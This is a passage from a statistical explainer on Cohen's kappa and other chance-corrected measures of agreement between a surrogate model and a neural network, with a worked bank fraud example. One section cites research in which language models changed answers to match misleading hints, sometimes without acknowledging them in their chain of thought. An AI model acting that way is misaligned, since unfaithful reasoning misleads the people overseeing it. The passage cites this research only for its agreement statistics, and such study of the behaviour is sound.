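3. Chance agreement is E = 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.0006 + 0.9506 = 0.9512.
4. Kappa is κ = (0.974 − 0.9512)/(1 − 0.9512) = 0.0228/0.0488, or about 0.47.

Kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreements. If the tree's labels kept the same shares but were independent of the network's, the two would disagree on 294 + 194 = 488 transactions. They disagree on 260, which is 47% fewer, and 1 − 260/488 again gives a kappa of 0.47.

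Now suppose another network labels 5,000 of 10,000 inputs positive, and its surrogate does too. They agree on 4,870 positives and 4,870 negatives, and they disagree on 130 inputs in each direction. The agreement rate is again 97.4 percent, with the same 260 disagreements. But independent labels would be expected to disagree on 5,000 inputs, so kappa is 1 − 260/5,000, or about 0.95.

If a network assigns its two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 regardless of the surrogate's label shares, and kappa is 2F − 1. A comparison with fairly balanced labels can have a lower agreement rate but a higher kappa than one with a dominant label. *Measurement in Health and Disease* compares 94 schoolchildren's questionnaire and interview answers about whether they had ever smoked. The two answers matched for 91.5 percent of the children, about six points below the bank tree's rate, but about a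 third of the children had never smoked, and kappa was 0.80.

In Python, scikit-learn's cohen_kappa_score function computes kappa from two lists of labels, one from each model. The two lists can be passed in either order, because kappa is symmetric. Each model has to give every input exactly one label, so a rule set without a fallback needs an extra label such as "none" for the inputs that no rule covers.

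### What "chance" means when neither model guesses

A trained network and a decision tree are normally deterministic, so each returns the same label whenever it is given the same input. Talk of chance agreement can therefore be confusing, especially since many explanations of kappa mention guessing. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which uses kappa to compare judges of AI-generated answers, describes kappa as discounting the agreement expected "even if both labelers guess according to their own label biases". The guessing here is hypothetical, but readers can easily take the phrase to mean that some of the actual labels were guesses.

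The baseline is a hypothetical surrogate that gives each label as often as the real one, but independently of the network's labels. The bank could produce one by shuffling the tree's labels among the transactions. On average, 6 of the 200 "fraud" labels would then fall on transactions that the network flags. Averaged over all possible shuffles, agreement with the network is exactly 95.12 percent. The real tree flags 120 of the transactions that the network flags, 20 times the average for shuffled labels.

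*Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) brings together models in which a judge either knows the right category or guesses, and derives a measure of agreement from each. Kappa equals that measure only under certain assumptions. Comparing a surrogate with its network doesn't require these assumptions, because the shuffled surrogate is a well-defined baseline without them.

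Kappa can also reveal a common mistake. If a sorting error puts the two models' labels in different orders, the effect is much like shuffling them. The bank will still find an agreement rate of around 95 percent, which looks normal, but kappa will be around zero.

The constant surrogate, which labels every transaction "legitimate", has an agreement rate of 97 percent. Its chance agreement is also 97 percent (0.97 × 1), so its kappa is zero. The first tree has a lower chance agreement, 95.12 percent, because it sometimes predicts "fraud". Kappa therefore compares each surrogate with its own baseline, and a surrogate can have a high kappa even if it agrees with the network less often than the constant surrogate does. For example, the bank's second tree reproduces all 300 of the network's fraud flags and adds 320 of its own. It agrees with the network on 96.8 percent of transactions, but its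 chance agreement is only 91.2 percent, so its kappa is 0.64.

These values are close to the trees' F1-scores for "fraud", which were 0.48 and 0.65. This is no coincidence. In terms of the four cells,

κ = 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)],

and as d grows while the other cells stay the same, this approaches 2a/(2a + b + c), which is F1. Adding the previous section's 90,000 routine transactions, which both models label "legitimate", would therefore raise the first tree's kappa only from 0.47 to 0.48.

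### Zero, negative values and the maximum

A kappa of 1 means the two models agree on every test input. A kappa of 0 means they agree exactly as often as expected from their label shares, and a negative kappa means they agree less often than that. If the network and the surrogate both give the same single label to every input, F and E are both 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0). This would happen with the bar exam models that predicted the same outcome for every student.

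The lowest value the formula allows is −E/(1 − E), for two models that never agree. This equals −1 when E is 0.5, as when the network's labels are evenly split and someone has accidentally swapped the surrogate's two labels. If the network gives most cases the same label, the surrogate can disagree with it on every case only by rarely giving that label. Suppose the bank's tree flagged 200 transactions and the network had flagged none of them. The two would still agree that 9,500 transactions are legitimate, and kappa would be (0.95 − 0.9512)/0.0488 = −0.02, only slightly below zero even though the two share no fraud flags.

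The maximum also depends on the label shares. The network flags 300 transactions and the tree flags 200, so they have to disagree on at least 100. In the best case, all 200 of the tree's flags match the network's. The agreement rate is then 99 percent, and kappa is

(0.99 − 0.9512)/(1 − 0.9512) = 0.0388/0.0488, or about 0.80.

For any number of labels, the highest agreement rate that the two models' label shares allow is the sum, over the labels, of the smaller of the two shares. Substituting this sum for F in the kappa formula gives the highest possible kappa, which is 1 only if the two models have identical label shares.

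The cap helps diagnose what is wrong with a surrogate. Of the first tree's 260 disagreements, 100 are unavoidable as long as it flags 200 transactions, and the other 160 arise because it flags the wrong ones. The second tree flags 620 transactions, so its kappa can't exceed 0.64. Its kappa equals that cap, so all of its disagreements come from flagging too many transactions.

Dividing kappa by its maximum makes little sense for a surrogate, because a faithful copy should also give each label about as often as the network does. The division would give the first tree 0.59 and the second tree a perfect 1.00, despite the second tree's 320 false flags. For two doctors with different ideas of how severe a case has to be, the adjustment might help to separate differences in judgement from differences in standards.

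*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) discusses the same dependence for vision networks and monkeys. In signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a score compared with a threshold, kappa depends on how closely the two scores are related and on where each threshold lies. In the paper's simulations, kappa changed even when only the thresholds did. So if the bank's tree outputs a score, the bank could try a different threshold before growing a larger tree, though it should choose the threshold on data that it doesn't use for the final test.

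### Several labels and ordered labels

With K labels, chance agreement is the share of cases the network assigns to a label multiplied by the share the surrogate assigns to it, summed over all labels. Deshpande and Desai (2026), in *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation*, write the same formula in counts, as the sum of each label's row total times its column total, divided by n².

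The bank's other network sorts transactions into "approve", "review" and "block", with shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Its surrogate gives these labels to 0.9205, 0.076 and 0.0035 of the transactions, so

E = 0.90 × 0.9205 + 0.08 × 0.076 + 0.02 × 0.0035 = 0.8346.

The agreement rate is 0.949, which gives a kappa of 0.1144/0.1654, or 0.69. The surrogate reproduces only 10 percent of the network's "block" labels, and kappa reveals this only slightly better than the agreement rate does. Changing all of the surrogate's "block" labels to "review" would hardly affect kappa.

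Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. But these three labels have an order, and approving a transaction that the network would block is worse than sending it to review. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 for such cases. It gives partial credit for near misses or, equivalently, a penalty to each kind of disagreement:

weighted κ = 1 − (total observed penalty)/(total penalty expected under independence).

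Linear weights penalize each disagreement by the number of steps between the two labels, and quadratic weights by the square of that number. The bank's surrogate is one step away from the network on 440 transactions and two steps away on 70, so the total linear penalty is 440 + 2 × 70 = 580. Under independence, the expected counts are 1,438.4 and 215.6, which give a total penalty of 1,869.6. Linearly weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 580/1,869.6 = 0.69.

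This is the same as plain kappa to two decimals. Two-step errors make up about 14 percent of the surrogate's disagreements and 13 percent of those expected by chance, so penalising them more heavily barely changes the ratio. If the surrogate sent the 60 transactions that it now approves but the network blocks to review, the agreement rate would stay at 94.9 percent and plain kappa would rise only to 0.70, but linear weighted kappa would rise to 0.73.

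The choice of weights can matter a great deal more. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, use the records of 149 Winnipeg patients whom two neurologists sorted into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43 percent of the patients. Plain kappa, calculated from the published table, is 0.21, but it rises to 0.60 if neighbouring classes count as full agreement. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the report gives the weights, and the person evaluating a surrogate should choose them before seeing the results. There is usually no good reason to use weights for labels that have no order, such as flower species.

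### The verbal bands

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale from a 1977 article. On this scale, agreement is "poor" if kappa is negative, "slight" from zero to 0.20, "fair" from 0.21, "moderate" from 0.41, "substantial" from 0.61 and "almost perfect" from 0.81.

On this scale, the bank's first tree shows moderate agreement with the network and its second tree substantial agreement. Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They offered the scale as a set of benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses, and gave no evidence that anything changes at 0.61 or 0.81. In their own example, the kappa for the Winnipeg patients is 0.208 before rounding, which falls between the end of "slight" (0.20) and the start of "fair" (0.21).

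Later authors have used the scale, or their own words, to describe kappas from very different comparisons. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, pairs of the most similar vision models had kappas of 0.87 to 0.88 ("almost perfect"). Kappa between people was 0.79 ("substantial") when they saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and 0.88 when they saw it for 200 milliseconds. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two partly covered images would activate part of a network more strongly. Kappas between participants, and between participants and simple strategies, were at most 0.40. They describe this as "systematic but fairly low agreement", and it would be "fair" on the 1977 scale.

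Another reason not to use the bands as pass marks for surrogates is that the network's label for an input is never ambiguous, since anyone with access can run the network and check. Two neurologists, by contrast, may disagree because a patient's record is ambiguous, and more training would not remove every such disagreement. The remaining disagreements between a surrogate and its network should be judged by how much harm they do, which depends on how the surrogate is used.

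Suppose a new tree flags 300 transactions, as many as the network, and has a kappa of 0.81. If their labels were independent, the two would be expected to disagree on 582 transactions, so they actually disagree on about 19 percent of that number, or 111. The tree therefore misses about 55 of the network's 300 fraud flags, or 18 percent, and flags about 55 transactions that the network doesn't. An investigator who wants a rough idea of what the network looks for may be happy with this tree. A regulator who wants to know whose transactions the network flags probably wouldn't call the agreement almost perfect.

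*Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of measures for judging data quality in medical AI, recommends reporting the percentage of agreement and a confidence interval alongside kappa, and warns against interpreting kappa without context. The agreement table provides most of that context for a surrogate.

### When 73 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.28

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the two figures can differ on real data. The study took 10,276 cases in which a language model had changed its answer to match a misleading hint in the question. Two automatic classifiers judged whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, acknowledged the hint. If it did, the classifier labelled the case "faithful". One classifier was a pipeline that searched for set phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three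 language models. The other was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Neither was built as a surrogate for the other, but both figures are calculated the same way as for a surrogate and its network.

The two classifiers gave the same label in 73.1 percent of cases. The pipeline labelled 82.6 percent of cases "faithful" and Sonnet 69.7 percent, so chance agreement was

0.826 × 0.697 + 0.174 × 0.303 = 0.628,

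and kappa was 0.28. A constant classifier that called every case faithful would have matched the pipeline 82.6 percent of the time, more often than Sonnet did.

Young also gives the counts for each of five types of hint. The last column below, calculated from those counts, is the highest kappa possible given how often each classifier assigns each label.

| Type of hint | Cases | Agreement | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
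|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 56.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 50.9% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 70.7% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.8% | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 82.3% | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The agreement rate is highest for the "unethical" hints, but kappa is highest for the "grader" hints. Both classifiers labelled a larger share of the "unethical" cases faithful, so more of their agreement on those cases would be expected by chance.

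For the sycophancy hints, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, kappa was only 0.06, which Young classes as slight agreement. Of the 1,097 cases that Sonnet labelled faithful, the pipeline gave all but two the same label, but it also labelled 883 others faithful. Kappa was almost as high as the label shares allowed, so its low value reflects different standards rather than unrelated judgements. Young attributes this to the pipeline checking for any mention of the hint, while Sonnet checks for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer.

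The pipeline would still be a bad surrogate for Sonnet. But someone trying to improve it could tell from the counts, though not from 56.5 percent or 0.06, that it needs a stricter criterion for "faithful".

### How often researchers report kappa for surrogates

Kappa is rare in research on global surrogates. Most papers, including *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, report the plain agreement rate. Researchers worried about a dominant label often use an F-score instead. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) averages the F-scores of all labels to measure how well rules reproduce a neural network, and *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021) recommends an F-score computed against the model's labels for imbalanced problems.

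Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) give the clearest example of kappa for rule-based surrogates in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*. They note that researchers compare the two models' decisions less often than their error rates. They trained three kinds of opaque model, none of them a neural network, on 30 public datasets and learned rules either from the true labels or from the model's labels. The table gives average kappas between the rules and the model, and each range covers four ways of learning the rules.

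| Opaque model | Rules from true labels, test data | Rules from model's labels, test data | Rules from model's labels, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.81–0.84 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Support vector machine | 0.72–0.77 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82–0.84 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.90–1.00 |

Learning from the model's labels clearly helped only for the support vector machines, probably because the random forests and boosted trees had reproduced their training labels almost perfectly. Replacing the true labels with the model's then changes very few of them, and the rules come out nearly the same. A surrogate for a network that has memorised its training data could have the same problem, and having the network label new inputs could avoid it.

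Kappa was also much higher on the training data than on the test data, as the agreement rate tends to be. The correction for chance doesn't remove the inflation that comes from measuring agreement on the training data. Kozielski and colleagues preferred one way of choosing rules largely because its training kappas were close to 1, but it had no consistent advantage on test data.

Published kappas between a tree and a neural network are harder to find. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (Mérida Montes de Oca, Kalogeratos and Mougeot, 2020) reports some, but its network starts as a copy of the tree, with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. Training then softens the sharp thresholds wherever this improves predictions, so kappa here measures how far the network's predictions have moved from the tree's. For the best network on each of five datasets,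 the average kappa over 30 repetitions ranged from 0.45 to 0.97.

The highest kappa, 0.967, was for the mushroom data. The network was 100 percent accurate there, so the agreement rate must equal the tree's accuracy, 98.3 percent. With that agreement rate, a kappa of 0.967 implies that chance agreement was about one half. The lowest kappa, 0.45, was for data on intestinal lesions, with 699 features but only 152 cases. This value is very imprecise because each test set had only about 38 cases and kappa varied widely between repetitions.

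Kappa appears in several neighbouring kinds of work, where it doesn't always measure fidelity:

- *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (2025) translates models so that they can run inside computer-network equipment, and uses kappa to compare their predictions with those of the version on a server. This is fidelity in the sense used here, although the purpose is speed and not explanation.
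- *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses kappa to compare surrogates with each other. Two surrogates can agree closely and both be poor copies of the original.
- Deshpande and Desai score short, readable formulas for telling stars, galaxies and quasars apart. One formula had a kappa of 0.89 on new data, but against the true labels, so it measures accuracy corrected for chance.
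- *Discovering Stock Price Prediction Rules of Bombay Stock Exchange* (2013) lists kappa and fidelity as separate measures of a rule set, and defines fidelity as the plain percentage of agreement with the network.

Readers who want a kappa will therefore usually have to calculate it from the agreement rate and both models' label shares. For example, *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* fits small trees to models that predict how much individual heart-failure patients benefit from a drug, and reports agreement rates between 77.6 and 82.3 percent. If those models split their labels evenly, the kappas are between 0.55 and 0.65. If the models assign one label to around 80 percent of patients, a surrogate that always predicts that label would agree with them about as often as the trees do.

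With two labels, the agreement rate F and the network's label shares are enough to calculate a range for kappa, because the surrogate's share of a label can differ from the network's by at most 1 − F. For the bank, F is 0.974 and the network labels 3 percent of transactions "fraud", so the tree must label between 0.4 and 5.6 percent "fraud". Chance agreement is 96.6 percent at the low end of that range and 91.7 percent at the high end, so kappa is between 0.23 and 0.69.

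## Where kappa misleads, and what other corrected measures give

Kappa depends both on how well the surrogate reproduces the network's labels and on how often the network gives each label. Suppose a surrogate matches 90 percent of a network's positive labels and 98 percent of its negative ones. If the network labels half the inputs positive, kappa is 0.88. If it labels 1 percent of them positive, kappa is 0.46, although the per-class agreement rates are the same and the overall agreement rate is higher.

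Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa, and several have proposed measures with a different baseline. The bank's first tree has a kappa of 0.47, but its scores on these other measures range from 0.13 to 0.97.

### The prevalence paradox

When the network labels 1 percent of inputs positive, the surrogate labels 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.88 percent positive. This gives

F = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9792,

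E = 0.01 × 0.0288 + 0.99 × 0.9712 = 0.9618,

κ = (0.9792 − 0.9618)/(1 − 0.9618) = 0.46.

The same calculation for other label shares shows how kappa falls as the positive label becomes rarer:

| Share the network labels positive | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa | Surrogate's positive labels that match the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 0.88 | 98% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 81.4% | 0.85 | 83% |
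| 1% | 97.9% | 96.2% | 0.46 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.08 | 4% |

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most subjects. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990, according to Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). In one of that paper's examples, two raters agree on 85 of 100 subjects, each says "yes" to about half of the 100, and kappa is 0.70. In another, the raters again agree on 85 subjects, but one says "yes" to 85 of the 100 and the other to 90, and kappa is only 0.32. Kappa can even be negative. If two raters both say "yes" to the same 90 subjects and disagree on the other ten, with each saying "yes" to five of them, kappa is −0.05 because chance agreement is 90.5 percent.

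### The bias paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that, at the same level of agreement, two raters can get a higher kappa when they use the labels at more different rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60 percent agreement. In the first, one rater says "yes" to 60 subjects and the other to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, the counts are 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26.

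Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that anyone reporting kappa should add two figures, a prevalence index and a bias index. In the notation of the agreement table,

PI = (a − d)/n and BI = (b − c)/n.

The bias index is simply the difference between the network's and the surrogate's share of positive labels. With two labels, chance agreement depends only on these two numbers:

E = (1 + PI² − BI²)/2.

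Both paradoxes follow from this formula. A prevalence index far from zero raises chance agreement, and a bias index far from zero lowers it. For the bank's first tree, PI is −0.95 and BI is 0.01, so E is (1 + 0.9025 − 0.0001)/2 = 0.9512. Nearly all of the correction comes from prevalence.

Among surrogates for the same network, the effect of bias is less simple. Here are three possible trees for the bank, each of which disagrees with the network on 260 of the 10,000 transactions:

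| Transactions the tree flags | Flags shared with the network | Flags missed | False flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 260 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 170 | 130 | 130 | 0.55 |
| 560 | 300 | 0 | 260 | 0.69 |

The tree that flags 560 transactions has a higher kappa than the one that flags exactly as many as the network. The tree that flags only 40 has the lowest kappa of all, although its count is also off by 260. At a fixed agreement rate, kappa here is higher for trees that reproduce more of the rare label. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the network flags, but not for someone who would have to investigate the 260 false flags.

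### Is a low kappa for a rare label wrong?

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, argues against kappa using two hypothetical raters. Each correctly classifies 90 percent of the people who have a trait and 90 percent of those who don't, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82 percent of people, however common the trait is. Kappa is 0.64 if half the people have the trait, 0.07 if 1 percent do, and zero if nobody does. Gwet finds this drop hard to explain, since the raters' accuracy stays the same.

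Kappa is zero when nobody has the trait because every positive label is then a mistake, and one rater's mistakes carry no information about the other's. If 1 percent have the trait, the second rater gives a positive label to 17 percent of the people whom the first rater labels positive, compared with 11 percent of people in general. A kappa of 0.07 accurately reflects that the two sets of positive labels are almost unrelated. It would be a bad measure of the raters' skill, but someone judging a surrogate wants to know whether its labels match the network's.

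The last column of the first table supports kappa in the same way. Wrongly flagging 2 percent of the negatives does little harm when half of the inputs are positive. When only 1 percent are positive, the same error rate produces more than twice as many false flags as correct ones. To keep a kappa of 0.88 while matching 90 percent of the positives, the surrogate could wrongly flag only about 0.14 percent of the negatives, or one in 700. A rare label is harder to reproduce reliably, and kappa reflects this.

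The critics are right that kappas from tasks with different label shares aren't comparable. If a method of extracting trees gets 0.88 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, its trees may have followed the network equally well on each label. Strongly uneven label shares also typically give kappa large standard errors, as Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*. If the bank's first tree missed 20 more of the network's flags, its agreement rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, but its kappa would drop from 0.47 to 0.40. For the network that splits 10,000 inputs evenly, 20 more disagreements would lower kappa by only 0.004.

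*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings instead of as a single number. Its measure for positive ratings is the same as the F1-score. This measure is symmetric, which is necessary when comparing two doctors because neither is the reference. When a surrogate is compared with a network, the network is the reference, so per-class agreement and precision give the same information in a form that is easier to act on.

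### The case against kappa for classifiers

Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, go further than Gwet and argue that kappa can rank classifiers in the wrong order. In one of their examples, a two-label table has one case in each of three cells and A cases in the fourth, which counts one kind of error. As A grows from 4 to 100, the share of correct labels falls from 29 to 2 percent, but kappa rises from −0.21 to −0.02.

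They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of labels written as ones and zeros:

MCC = (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

In the same example it falls from −0.30 to −0.49, as it should.

This is a weaker objection for surrogates than it sounds. Every such reversal in Delgado and Tibau's paper occurs where kappa is negative. A surrogate fitted to the network's labels should rarely get there, and if it does, someone has probably swapped the labels. The number of cases with each true label also changes as A grows, so the example does not compare two classifiers on the same cases. With two labels, one network and one set of test inputs, kappa can't reverse in this way. Writing R_pos and R_neg for the per-class agreement rates,

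κ = 2s_N(1 − s_N)(R_pos + R_neg − 1)/[s_N(1 − s_S) + s_S(1 − s_N)],

and differentiating shows that kappa always rises if one of these rates rises and the other stays the same.

Kappa and MCC are also close to each other when they are positive. Delgado and Tibau show that both are averages of the same two quantities, the agreement on "fraud" and the precision, each corrected for chance. For the bank's first tree, the corrected agreement is (0.40 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.39 and the corrected precision is (0.60 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03) = 0.59. Kappa is the harmonic mean of these two values, 0.47, and MCC is their geometric mean, 0.48. Kappa and MCC are equal if the surrogate misses as many flags as it adds.

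Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, compared the two measures on a large number of possible tables. Where both were positive, the largest gap between them was 0.11. The gap tends to be smaller in real examples. *Seeing Clearly without Training* used three AI judges to decide whether other models' answers contained hallucinations, and reports both measures for each judge's agreement with the other two. The two measures differ by less than 0.005 for every judge.

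Chicco and colleagues still prefer MCC, mainly because of negative values. For example, if all the cases are positive and a classifier calls them all negative, kappa is zero, while MCC is −1 under the convention they use. But they don't regard the prevalence paradox as a problem. They write that low scores are welcome when accuracy is high but the classification is still far from perfect, which is the same defence given above. Switching to MCC would not remove the paradox anyway. For the surrogate that matches 90 percent of positives and 98 percent of negatives, MCC falls from 0.88 to 0.52 as the share of positives falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

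### Other baselines on the bank's transactions

Most of the alternatives other than MCC keep the form of kappa, (F − baseline)/(1 − baseline), and change only the baseline. The table applies the alternatives to the bank's three surrogates. The constant surrogate flags nothing. The first tree reproduces 120 of the network's 300 flags and adds 80 false ones, and the second tree reproduces all 300 and adds 320 false ones.

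| Measure | Baseline for the first tree | Constant surrogate | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 95.12% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Scott's pi | 95.125% | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Matthews correlation | none | undefined | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Improvement over the constant surrogate | 97% | 0 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 50% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 4.875% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

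**Scott's pi**, from 1955, averages the two models' label shares before calculating chance agreement. The network flags 3 percent of transactions and the first tree 2 percent, so the average is 2.5 percent and the baseline is 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.95125. With two labels, this baseline exceeds kappa's by half the squared difference between the label shares, so pi is never higher than kappa. Pi measures agreement beyond what two models would reach if they drew their labels at random from a common pool. It therefore makes no allowance for a surrogate that uses a label too often or too rarely, which makes it slightly better suited to fidelity than kappa, though the difference is usually too small to matter in practice.

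**Krippendorff's alpha** extends Scott's pi to handle more than two sets of labels, missing labels and ordered labels. For two complete lists of n unordered labels, it equals pi plus (1 − pi)/(2n), so for the bank it is also 0.47. It could be useful for checking how well trees from several trainings of a network agree.

**Improvement over the constant surrogate** uses the dominant label's share as the baseline. The constant surrogate disagrees with the network on 300 transactions and the first tree on 260, so the tree removes 13 percent of the disagreements. This is the most demanding measure in the table. It shows what fraction of mistakes someone would avoid by using the tree to predict the network instead of always guessing "legitimate". It has the same weakness as using the constant surrogate as a baseline for the plain agreement rate. The second tree scores −0.07 even though it reproduces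 every fraud flag.

**Prevalence-adjusted kappa**, which Byrt and colleagues proposed as a correction for both paradoxes, is 2F − 1. Gwet describes the same formula as the S coefficient of Bennett and colleagues (1954). The measure's baseline is always one half, the agreement rate of a surrogate that labels each transaction by coin toss. That baseline is very easy to beat when the network flags 3 percent of transactions. Because the measure only rescales F, it ranks surrogates exactly as the agreement rate does and adds no information.

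**Gwet's AC1** has the least intuitive baseline, 2P(1 − P), where P is the average share of positive labels. For the first tree this is 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.04875. With two labels, it is exactly one minus the baseline of Scott's pi, so as one label becomes more dominant, Scott's baseline approaches 100 percent and Gwet's approaches zero. Gwet argues that when most cases fall into a single cell of the table, chance agreement should be low, and that a corrected measure should stay reasonably close to the uncorrected agreement rate.

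That may be sensible for two doctors who independently examine 1,000 patients and agree that 950 are healthy. Each agreement may reflect a careful diagnosis, and nobody suspects either doctor of calling every patient healthy. With a surrogate, that suspicion is reasonable, because tree learners can produce the constant surrogate or something very close to it. To two decimals, AC1 is 0.97 for both the constant surrogate and the first tree.

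Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala introduced. It is the sum of the squared diagonal cells divided by the sum of the products of each label's row and column totals. In their comparison, B was the least affected by the paradoxes, but they counted its closeness to the observed agreement as an advantage. For the bank, B is 0.97 for all three surrogates, so a measure that removes the prevalence paradox in this way also fails to distinguish a tree from no tree.

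When one label dominates the network's outputs, the measures therefore fall into two groups. Kappa, pi and MCC measure how far the surrogate's labels depend on the network's, and reporting more than one of them adds little. AC1, the B-statistic and prevalence-adjusted kappa mostly reflect how often the labels match, which the agreement rate shows more directly. An AC1 of 0.97, even when reported as "chance-corrected fidelity", does not rule out a surrogate that gives every input the same label.

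### Discounting agreement that comes from being right

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from the label shares, but not for agreement that arises because the network and the surrogate are both good at the task. Suppose each is 95 percent accurate on two equally common labels, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of inputs, which gives a kappa of 0.81, even though the surrogate does not help predict which inputs the network gets wrong.

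Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure that would be zero here. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people solve the same task in the same way, which similar accuracies can't establish. Their measure, error consistency, replaces each label with "right" or "wrong" and calculates kappa on the result. If C is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, the expected share for independent models is

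C_exp = A_N × A_S + (1 − A_N)(1 − A_S),

and error consistency is

(C − C_exp)/(1 − C_exp).

With two labels, models that are both wrong give the same label, so C is equal to the agreement rate F. This makes it possible to calculate error consistency from the averages that Craven and Shavlik published for TREPAN. For heart disease, the two accuracies and the agreement rate give:

C_exp = 0.845 × 0.818 + 0.155 × 0.182 = 0.719

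Error consistency = (0.941 − 0.719)/(1 − 0.719) = 0.79

For promoters, C_exp is 0.805 and error consistency is only 0.27. Craven's thesis provides a second set of trees for each task:

| Task | Agreement rate, paper | Error consistency, paper | Agreement rate, thesis | Error consistency, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 0.79 | 96.0% | 0.85 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 0.74 | 96.8% | 0.79 |
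| Protein coding | 92.4% | 0.44 | 94.1% | 0.51 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 0.27 | 89.1% | 0.44 |

(Averaging over the test parts first and then applying the formula can give a slightly different result from averaging the error consistency of each part.)

These figures rank the tasks in much the same order as the share of repeated errors did, but error consistency adds a comparison with chance. A tree whose errors were independent of the network's would still repeat about 18 percent of the network's errors for heart disease and 12 percent for promoters, because those are the trees' overall error rates.

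However, two models can err on the same inputs more often than expected from independent errors because some inputs are difficult for any model. Geirhos and colleagues showed networks and people the same altered pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. The sixteen standard networks differed in architecture, yet their error consistency with one another was higher than that between people. Their consistency with people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. None of these networks had learned from another's labels, so a positive error consistency between a surrogate and its network doesn't prove that the surrogate copied the errors.

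A better comparison would be a tree of the same size trained on the true labels. If it shares as many errors with the network as the surrogate does, the difficulty of the cases probably explains the shared errors. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that two systems work the same way. For example, quicksort and mergesort sort a list by different procedures but always return the same result.

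### CAPA

Error consistency counts two different wrong labels as agreement, which is a drawback when a task has more than two labels. TREPAN's telephone task has three. The published averages are consistent with the ensemble and the tree giving different wrong labels in anywhere from 0 to 8.7 percent of cases. Error consistency would be 0.77 at 0 percent and 0.96 at 8.7 percent, so a tree that contradicted the ensemble more often when both were wrong would score higher.

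*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which was designed to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option. The observed agreement on one question is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. This equals the sum over the options of p₁(option) × p₂(option), and CAPA averages it over all the questions.

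For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let m be the number of options. If every question has the same number of options,

C_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1).

The first term covers agreement on the correct option, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the observed agreement minus C_exp, all divided by 1 − C_exp.

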